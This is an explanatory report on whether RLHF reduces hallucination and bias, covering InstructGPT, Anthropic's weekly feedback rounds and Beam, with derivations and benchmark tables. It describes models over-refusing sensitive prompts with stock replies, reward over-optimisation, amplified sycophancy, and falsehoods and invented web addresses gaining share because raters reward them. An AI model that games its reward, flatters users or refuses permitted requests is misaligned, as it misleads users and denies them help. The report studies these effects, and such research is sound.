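# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces hallucination and bias in production language models, and how quickly

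## How human feedback training works, and how hallucination and bias are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model trains to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Developers have used some version of it to train most chatbots since then.

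Developers hoped RLHF would reduce hallucination and bias as well as make models obedient. Language models state falsehoods fluently, which is called hallucination. They also treat social groups differently in ways that reflect their training text, which is one form of bias. A person comparing two answers can mark down either fault, but the training rewards the answers people choose, whether or not those answers are true or fair, and people also choose answers for their length, tone and agreement with their own opinions. Whether RLHF reduces hallucination and bias in the models people use, and how fast, therefore depends a good deal on how the training works and what the tests measure.

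### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It learns the errors in that text along with the knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

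Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the base model is trained to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT's developers hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant because the people it imitates were writing as one.

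Next, the contractors compared answers by ranking four to nine of them for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed about a pair roughly 73% of the time, so the data contain plenty of disagreement before any model learns from them.

A reward model turns these choices into a number. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which, for two answers A and B to the same prompt,

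P(people choose A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 0.5 means people choose the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means they choose it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose choices they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time, which is close to how often the labellers agreed with each other.

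In the last stage the language model, which the field now calls the policy, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. The score is not the whole of the reward, though:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

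Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the SFT model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers include this penalty because the reward model was trained only on answers from earlier versions of the model. Its scores become unreliable for answers far from those, and the policy can learn to produce bad answers that score well, a problem called reward over-optimisation.

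Developers have since changed parts of this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. DPO has the same penalised objective and still depends on human preferences. AI feedback keeps the training process but uses a language model as the judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a language model that compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes. Every two weeks, human annotators label answers from the latest checkpoints so that Reflection can correct the automatic judges when they drift from human preferences. A verifiable reward replaces preferences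 with a program that checks whether the answer to a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way. Improvements from verifiable rewards are not evidence about human feedback, even if a company reports both as reinforcement learning.

### Which behaviours the training amplifies

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

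π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. In words: take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this solution. The policy cannot affect the first term. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals the solution, so every other policy does worse.

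In this idealised picture, RLHF adds no facts and only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already have given. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

A general rule about behaviours follows. Write s for 1/β, the strength of the optimisation, and let g(y) equal 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as stating a falsehood with confidence, and 0 if it does not. Taking the logarithm of the solution gives

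log π(y) = log π₀(y) + s·r(y) − log Z

As s grows, the right-hand side changes at the rate r(y) − E[r], where E[r] is the average reward under the policy at that strength. (The derivative of log Z with respect to s is exactly that average.) Answers that beat the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Weighting by g(y) and averaging over answers gives the rate at which the behaviour itself changes:

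dE[g]/ds = E[g·r] − E[g]·E[r] = Cov(g, r)

So as optimisation strengthens, a behaviour becomes more common when it correlates positively with reward among the current policy's answers. For a yes-or-no behaviour with frequency p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with the behaviour and answers without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the total change in a behaviour since the start of training has the same sign as the covariance, under the starting policy, between the behaviour and exp(r/β). (The paper's β is 1/β in the notation used here.) The paper is about sycophancy, the habit of putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, but the theorem holds for any behaviour that one can score.

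Suppose a model answers a question with a confident falsehood 30% of the time and a hedged truth 70% of the time, and β is 0.5. If the reward model scores the falsehood 0.5 higher than the truth, perhaps because it reads better, the multiplier is exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72. This turns 0.30 into 0.82 against an unchanged 0.70 for the truth, so after rescaling the false answer has a probability of about 54%. With the same starting model and algorithm, scoring the falsehood 0.5 lower gives a multiplier of 0.37 and a probability of about 14%. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.5 in the falsehood's favor means that raters prefer it only 62% of the time, but that is enough to make it the model's usual answer. Halving β to 0.25 changes the two probabilities to about 76% and 5%.

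The words "current policy" in the rule matter because the correlation can change sign during training, so a good result early on doesn't guarantee a good result later. For example, the 30% of answers that are false might consist of 29% that are clumsy, with a reward of −0.5, and 1% that are very persuasive, with a reward of 2, while true answers have a reward of 0. False answers then score worse than true ones on average, and gentle optimisation, at a β of 1, reduces their share to 26%. With stronger optimisation, at a β of 0.5, their share rises to 48%, and most of them are the persuasive kind. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that stronger optimisation gives more weight to the few answers with extreme rewards.

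PPO approximates this ideal end point only if it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. A version of the rule has also been measured for the training that leads up to that point. Reflection trained Beam with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. In its report, Reflection derives an equation in which the log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate proportional to its reward advantage times p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's probability. If that is right, a behaviour found in 1% of answers moves about 25 times more slowly than an equally well-rewarded one found in half of them. The developers fitted the equation's one constant on a single run and then predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Predictions and outcomes correlated at 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler estimate based on the best reward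 the starting model could reach in several attempts. Those runs test the equation for reward. The evidence on particular behaviours is thinner, and consists of correct forecasts of whether some misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same question with a formal framework for the training pressures that make a trait more common.

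Beam's starting model declined to answer so rarely that the reward had almost no refusals to reinforce. Reflection first had to teach it to decline, using a set of SFT examples, two thirds of which were refusals to guess.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as fluent output that is factually wrong, unsupported or unfaithful to its context. This definition covers two different failures. Closed-domain hallucination occurs when the user supplies a text, such as an article to summarise, and the answer contains something the text does not support. Open-domain hallucination is a factual error about the world in an answer given without such a text.

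The survey literature makes similar distinctions in different terms. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates faithfulness to the input from factuality, and output that contradicts a source from output that adds to it. An addition can be true. In the survey's example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a date for the manuscript that the source does not mention. If the date is right, a closed-domain test still counts it as a hallucination, but an open-domain test does not. Because the two kinds of test measure different things, a fall in the hallucination rate on one is weak evidence about the rate on the other.

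A false answer does not always mean that the model lacked the fact. Hu and colleagues asked eight configurations of current models which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact on its own. If models can often already produce the right answer, RLHF can reduce falsehoods by reweighting answers, without adding knowledge.

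Abstention means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it answers with 80% confidence. Researchers measure confidence using either the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure the model states in words, and the two can differ.

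Because models can abstain, a single error rate says little. Every reply to a factual question is right, wrong or an abstention, and the three shares add up to 100%. Four invented models, each with 100 questions to answer, show what can go wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right when it answers | Wrong as a share of replies that are not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
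| B | 48 | 12 | 40 | 80% | 23% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | no answers | 0% |
| D | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

B makes about a quarter as many errors as A but gets slightly fewer questions right, so whether it looks better or worse than A depends on whether one looks at errors or accuracy. C makes no errors but is useless. The Beam report, among others, defines hallucination by the measure in the last column, on which D does exactly as badly as A despite making a fifth as many errors. A claim that "hallucination fell by half" can therefore mean several things, and the first step in interpreting it is to find the denominator.

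The Beam report gives accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately for this reason, and its training on factual questions illustrates the trade-off. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above one half. If abstentions scored 0, guessing would be the better policy at any odds. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy stayed roughly stable on questions the model could already answer. The developers conclude that the model learned when to answer but did not learn new facts.

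The rates also depend on settings unrelated to training, such as reasoning effort, so two tests of the same model can produce different rates if the model reasons for longer in one of them. Before this training, Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. After the training, it did so on 12%.

### Five benchmarks

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, tests whether a model repeats popular errors. It has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage in any comparison, so Ouyang and colleagues also checked their results on the questions not chosen this way. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a truthfulness score needs to be read with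 a score for informativeness. In the multiple-choice version, many of the right answers can be guessed from patterns in the wording of the options. The questions have also been public for years and may well be in models' training data.

SimpleQA, released by OpenAI in 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the rate of each can be measured. Every question had to be one that GPT-4 got wrong at least once, so error rates on the test are far higher than in ordinary use. Some reference answers are mistaken. The test is much easier for a model with a search tool, and results on short answers reveal little about errors in long ones.

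Bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how it treats or describes social groups or political positions. The common tests cover social groups, and each measures only a narrow part of that bias.

Winogender (2018), by Rachel Rudinger and colleagues, has 720 sentences built from templates, in which a pronoun refers either to someone with a stated occupation or to another person. Versions of the same sentence differ only in the pronoun's gender. A model shows a stereotype if it links "he" to the surgeon more readily than it links "she" to the surgeon. The set is small, in English, and covers only gender and occupation. Rudinger and colleagues warned that it can demonstrate bias but cannot prove its absence.

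CrowS-Pairs (2020), by Nikita Nangia and colleagues, contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, across nine kinds of bias. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences in each pair, and an unbiased model should give the stereotype the higher probability half of the time. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed the pairs in 2021 and found many that were muddled, ungrammatical or not about a recognisable stereotype. The probability a chatbot assigns to a ready-made sentence may also have little to do with what it writes to users, which is what RLHF trains.

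Alicia Parrish and colleagues introduced BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in 2021. Each of its more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them was bad at maths. One version of the text leaves out the information needed to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown", and the other includes it. A model that always picks "unknown" looks unbiased on the first version but fails the second, so the two scores should be reported together, as should error and abstention rates. BBQ tests for American stereotypes, and a model that does well on its multiple-choice questions may still show bias in open conversation.

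### Steps, rounds and releases

The speed of RLHF can be measured in optimisation steps or in rounds. An optimisation step is a single update of the policy from a batch of scored answers. In a round, which contains many steps, people judge answers from the latest policy, and developers retrain the reward model on those judgments and then train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each. The final model had trained for 24,000 steps when each round continued from the previous policy, but for only 6,000, with a reward model trained on better feedback, when each round restarted from the SFT model. A difference between the first and fourth rounds can therefore come from more training or from better feedback, and the round number alone does not show which.

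The training target may even change from one round to the next. Beam's annotators at first gave the most weight to how fully an answer covered the request. Once later checkpoints did this well, the annotators gave more weight to whether the answer stayed on point.

A release is a new version of a model that the public can use. Developers may run many rounds of feedback training between two releases, or none, and they may change much else besides the feedback. This report therefore keeps two grades of evidence separate.

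The stronger grade of evidence comes from comparing one model before and after RLHF. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its fine-tuning on human data, so any difference between them on a fair test has to come from that. Comparing InstructGPT with the base model attributes the effect of the demonstrations to RLHF, so isolating the reward stage requires a comparison with the SFT model. Base models also do badly on questions partly because they do not treat them as requests for an answer, so Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 a second time with a prompt that put it into an instruction-following mode.

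The weaker grade of evidence comes from comparing successive releases. The newer model may have a different base model, fresher data, a search tool, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or more time to reason. If it hallucinates half as often, human feedback may account for all of the improvement or none of it. Feedback may even have increased hallucination while other changes more than offset the increase. Users can still learn from these comparisons how the released models perform, which they often can't learn from same-model experiments because companies seldom publish results for intermediate checkpoints.

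Beam shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of human feedback in a single release. Reflection trained two separate models from one checkpoint, one for coding and reasoning and one for conversation, safety and accuracy. It then trained the public model to match the two models' word-by-word probabilities, using no reward in that final stage. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose index penalises wrong answers, the reasoning model scored 0.2, the conversational model 10.7 and the public model 11.3. The gap between the first two cannot safely be attributed to human feedback, because they had different demonstrations as well as different rewards, and the part of the training aimed at factual errors used an automatic judge that checked answers against a reference, not human preferences.

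## InstructGPT against GPT-3 after human feedback training

The effect of feedback is easier to isolate in InstructGPT than in Beam, because OpenAI published results from successive stages of InstructGPT's training. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid interface through which customers' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. People have since cited the study behind the release as evidence that RLHF halves hallucination and as evidence that RLHF makes it worse. Both claims rest on real comparisons, the first with GPT-3 and the second with the SFT model.

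### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI recruited its labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It picked people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and who wrote good answers to sensitive prompts. Nineteen of the 40 or so labellers answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data seldom show where labellers would have disagreed.

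The study used roughly 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers wrote some of the prompts in the first two sets. The reinforcement learning prompts all came from API customers and needed no human labels.

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), all using the same reward model. They trained one version of each with plain PPO and another with a method called PPO-ptx, which mixed in further training on GPT-3's original text. They added this training because plain PPO had made the models worse at some standard language tests. "InstructGPT" means the PPO-ptx version.

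OpenAI trained and tested the models using different priorities. It told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, though a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

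### Hallucination on supplied texts

Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers found hallucinations in 21% of InstructGPT's answers on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. These tasks (summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text) made up only about 9% of the API prompts, while open-ended writing made up 46%.

Some of GPT-3's 41% hallucination rate probably comes from failing to follow instructions rather than from getting facts wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a list of similar requests, starting with one about gravity. A model that does not recognise a request for a summary will often write things that are not in the article. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the prompt that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. The paper's chart of hallucination rates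 includes this prompted GPT-3, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

It did print numbers for three of the five models in the chart, in the results table of OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. They combine all three model sizes:

| Model | Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| SFT | 7.8% | 0.206 |
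| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

On supplied texts, all of the reduction in hallucinations came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and reinforcement learning reversed part of it. Training GPT-3 to imitate the labellers' answers cut its hallucination rate by 33.6 percentage points, or about four fifths. The model that also went through reinforcement learning hallucinated more than twice as often as the SFT model, a rise of 9.4 points. OpenAI's table gives that model's rate as 17.2%, but the paper gives 21%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. With the paper's figure, the rise is about 13 points.

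The error bars in the paper's chart are 95% confidence intervals, but OpenAI did not give their widths as numbers. A rough calculation suggests that the gap between 7.8% and 17.2% is not due to chance. About 100 independent ratings of each model would make a gap of that size statistically significant, and the test set had about 3,200 prompts, roughly 12% of them closed-domain.

A more serious problem is that reinforcement learning started from a different model than the SFT model in the table. That starting model went through the demonstrations only twice, compared with 16 times for the SFT model, and its training mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues give no hallucination rate for it. Part of the rise from 7.8% may therefore come from the lighter fine-tuning rather than the reward.

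Still, there is reason to think the reward played a part. Labellers who put helpfulness first may well prefer a fuller summary even if it contains an invented detail, and training on that preference would make such details more common. The SFT model may also have hallucinated less because it wrote less, since a short summary has less room for invention. In a separate test of toxic language, labellers liked its text least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its responses may have been very short or degenerate. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model 73% of the time, even when their instructions put truthfulness first. But most of those prompts asked for things like stories and ideas, so a model could win easily overall while getting worse at sticking to the article it was summarizing.

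### Truthfulness without a supplied text

The pattern reverses on TruthfulQA, where OpenAI's table shows the SFT model doing no better than GPT-3 and InstructGPT scoring about twice as high. The appendix to Ouyang et al. gives separate results for the 175-billion-parameter models. With the questions in a plain question-and-answer format, GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative 25% of the time, compared with 27% for the SFT model, 69% for InstructGPT and 75% for the plain PPO version.

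Those percentages overstate the gains from reinforcement learning (PPO) because they come from automatic graders, a problem that Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, for pointing out. When people graded the answers, the improvement was "small but significant". In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues claimed that InstructGPT was truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. In the NeurIPS version, they claimed only that it was so "more often". The gain remained, though it was a couple of percentage points smaller, on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not chosen to make GPT-3 fail. However, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

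Mixing in GPT-3's original training text may explain that exception. On the automatic scores, the smallest model was both truthful and informative 52% of the time after plain PPO, but 29% with the mixing. Web text contains many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mixing can bring back unwanted behaviour from the original data.

Abstention explains part of the difference between the SFT and PPO models. In another version of the test, the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The largest SFT model was then truthful 85% of the time but both truthful and informative only 21% of the time, so most of its truthful replies were uninformative. The plain PPO model was truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 59% of the time. For InstructGPT the figures were 61% and 32%, and it was less truthful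 with this instruction than without it.

The feedback seems to have caused some of the remaining errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that "some experts" believe a sock helps the brain to leave its altered state, but that no hard evidence supports the theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few questions with false premises. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The labellers had instructions to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general.

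### Bias and toxicity

Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on Winogender or CrowS-Pairs. They did not score these tests in the usual way, however. For each pair of sentences, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she", they turned the model's probabilities into two shares that add up to one and computed the entropy:

H = −P₁ log₂ P₁ − P₂ log₂ P₂

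An even split of probability between the two sentences in a pair gives the maximum entropy of 1 bit, which Ouyang and colleagues treat as unbiased. A 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits whichever sentence the model favours. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly opposes it in the other half would therefore count as unbiased in the standard CrowS-Pairs test but heavily biased here. The score measures certainty, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructed models seemed more certain whether or not the output was a stereotype.

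These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with average scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, in the last three rows:

| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender entropy, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender entropy, "respectful" | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
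| CrowS-Pairs entropy, "respectful" | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, "respectful" | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, "biased and offensive" | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT's entropy on the two bias tests is almost identical to GPT-3's. This is weak evidence that human feedback does not change bias, because plain PPO lowered the entropy on both tests, and only the version that also trained on GPT-3's pretraining text returned to GPT-3's level. Both tests also use the probabilities of ready-made sentences, which training on pretraining text tends to preserve.

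Toxicity means rude or disrespectful language, which is different from treating groups unequally. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. The SFT model's average toxicity score was 0.199, close to InstructGPT's 0.196, so the reward stage contributed little. When instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. The training had mainly made the model better at following the prompt.

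DisinfoLab, a student-led think tank at the College of William & Mary, collected 1,645 completions about race and nationality, religion, gender and sexuality, and classed each as positive, neutral or negative towards the people it described. Jeremy Swack, Aaraj Vij and Thomas Plant described the test in Diplomatic Courier in March 2022. The negative share was 43.83% for GPT-3 and 38.36% for InstructGPT, a fall of about an eighth. For Google Search's completions it was 30.15%. Negative completions about religion fell most, by about 17%, while results for gender and sexuality got slightly worse.

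If each model produced 1,645 independent completions, the 95% interval for the overall fall is about 2 to 9 percentage points. Completions about the same few groups are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

DisinfoLab's result is compatible with the flat scores on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. A model can write fewer hostile sentences about every religion and still associate mechanics with men. DisinfoLab's headline figure also measures how negative the completions were overall rather than differences between groups, so it could fall while those differences stayed the same.

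The fall also may not be due to RLHF. DisinfoLab tested the product, and OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had trained its API models with the same feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about the API models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, concludes that this method was apparently not RLHF in the technical sense. DisinfoLab's figures are therefore evidence about human feedback data, and only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

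### One training effort

The reinforcement learning that followed the SFT stage was short. The models produced about 256,000 answers in batches of 512, or roughly 500 batches. For the largest model this took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Hallucination rose and truthfulness improved during the reinforcement learning, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report when in the 500 batches either change happened.

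The researchers also doubled the smallest model's training to 512,000 answers and tracked its scores on two reading comprehension tests, one of which includes questions that the passage cannot answer. The model began above GPT-3 on both and ended slightly below it. This suggests that training for longer against a fixed reward model can weaken some abilities, but it doesn't show what new feedback would do.

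Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can run further rounds of feedback indefinitely. In their own data, most comparisons were between answers from SFT models and only some involved PPO models, so labellers had limited opportunity to mark down the fabrications that reinforcement learning had made more common. Another round might have brought the hallucination rate back towards the SFT model's 8%. It might also have pushed the rate higher, because labellers producing training data were still told to put helpfulness first. Finding out which would take several rounds, with the same measurement after each.

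## Anthropic's weekly feedback rounds and the five versions of Llama 2

Anthropic updated its models with new human feedback roughly once a week for about five weeks and published its results in April 2022. Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. In both cases the later models won more comparisons than the earlier ones, which is good evidence about how fast preference improves. But neither company published a truthfulness or bias score for each round, so the two cases are poor evidence about how fast hallucination falls.

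Developers ordinarily run RLHF in repeated rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process of updating preference data, reward models and safety policies.

### Anthropic's weekly cycle

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

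Anthropic first collected 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons from a model with no preference training. It gathered another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons by rejection sampling, which means generating several replies (usually 16) and showing the worker the one an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness, came from the RLHF models that Anthropic replaced each week.

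Each week Anthropic trained the best policy it could and had workers compare that policy's replies. It added the new comparisons to all the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. Gains in later models can therefore be attributed to better data rather than to a longer chain of updates, whereas either could explain gains in simulated rounds where each policy continues from the last. RLHF narrows the range of replies a model gives, so Anthropic used several snapshots at once to keep the comparisons varied.

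### Why high scores called for new data

In Anthropic's runs, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The idealised solution given earlier accounts for this. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward among the starting model's answers. At a small optimisation strength s, the average reward rises by about sσ² and the KL divergence is about s²σ²/2, so

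gain in reward ≈ σ √(2 × KL)

Doubling the gain takes four times as much movement. Any other behaviour follows the same curve at first, scaled by its correlation with the reward. Suppose 30% of answers are false and falsehood correlates with reward at −0.1. Half a nat of movement then cuts the false share by about 4.6 percentage points, and cutting it by another 4.6 points takes 1.5 more nats, if the approximation still holds at that distance.

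The reward becomes less reliable as the policy trains. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the independent one did. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of comparisons at the high end of the reward range.

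Weekly collection filled that part of the range, but the new comparisons were harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on the original data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the data from RLHF models. Old comparisons can also quickly become less useful for predicting new choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on repeatedly improving engaging chat models in production, reports that reward models predicted choices in later batches only about 55–60% of the time for one type of chat data and 50–55% for another, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

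Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that no longer predicts what people prefer, but they don't help when people prefer something false. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. By the covariance rule, training on that preference makes invented addresses more common, and another week of comparisons from the same workers would reinforce this effect.

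The reward model also sometimes favoured polished, misleading answers over admissions of ignorance. It chose correctly in 86% of comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but its three most confident mistakes were all of this kind. In the worst one, the answer it preferred stated that the United States has 270 presidential electors (it has 538) and that a candidate needs 250 to win. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so this example may exaggerate the problem in ordinary use.

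### The comparison with static data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly cycle to those trained only on the earlier, static data. But the weekly models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on the original 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original, rejection-sampling and weekly data. All other settings were the same, and workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

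This rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because another third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The workers may also account for some of the difference. Bai and colleagues say that the workforce changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. The test also measured only which policy people found more helpful, so a policy that invented more web addresses could still have won.

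Even as a measure of workers' preferences, the reward model's score overstated how much the models improved. When workers compared snapshots from the final weekly run, they found a good deal of improvement, but less than the score predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because workers' conversations with the models differed from the prompts used in training.

Retraining did reduce some faults. Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and the policies had learned to refuse faster than they had learned to be helpful. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. It could do so because its researchers had noticed the fault in the replies, and a stock phrase is much easier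 to notice than a wrong date.

### Truthfulness and bias in Anthropic's models

RLHF raised scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA for Anthropic's large models, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues say the gain was a bit less than half of what a plain model gets from seeing worked examples in its prompt. This is cleaner evidence for the reward stage than most of the InstructGPT results, because Anthropic did not fine-tune on human-written demonstrations. But it first trained the model to behave as if it had read a prompt about being helpful and honest, which may account for some of the gain over the plain model.

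The models in this test had trained only on the static data, so the result shows what one pass of RLHF can do for truthfulness, but not whether the weekly rounds increased or reduced that gain. RLHF improved the larger models' scores on every other standard test Anthropic ran except TriviaQA, where models must recall facts without being given answer options. A model can get better at rejecting popular misconceptions without getting better at recalling facts. Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

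To measure bias, Anthropic had its models complete sentences about people of different races and religions and scored the tone of the results. RLHF made the tone much more positive for every group, but Bai and colleagues could not say whether the differences between groups had changed, partly because the automatic scorer was unreliable. It gave a score near zero to a sentence describing an atheist man as sceptical of dogma and guided by reason and observation, although that description is not insulting. A simplified version of BBQ did not help either, since even the models without RLHF looked unbiased on it.

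The gender test was more informative. Anthropic asked its models to complete sentences such as "For work, the lady is a ..." and looked at the probability of 76 occupations. For each occupation O, the bias score is the average, over 12 pairs of words such as lady and gentleman, of

log [P(O | female word) / P(O | male word)]

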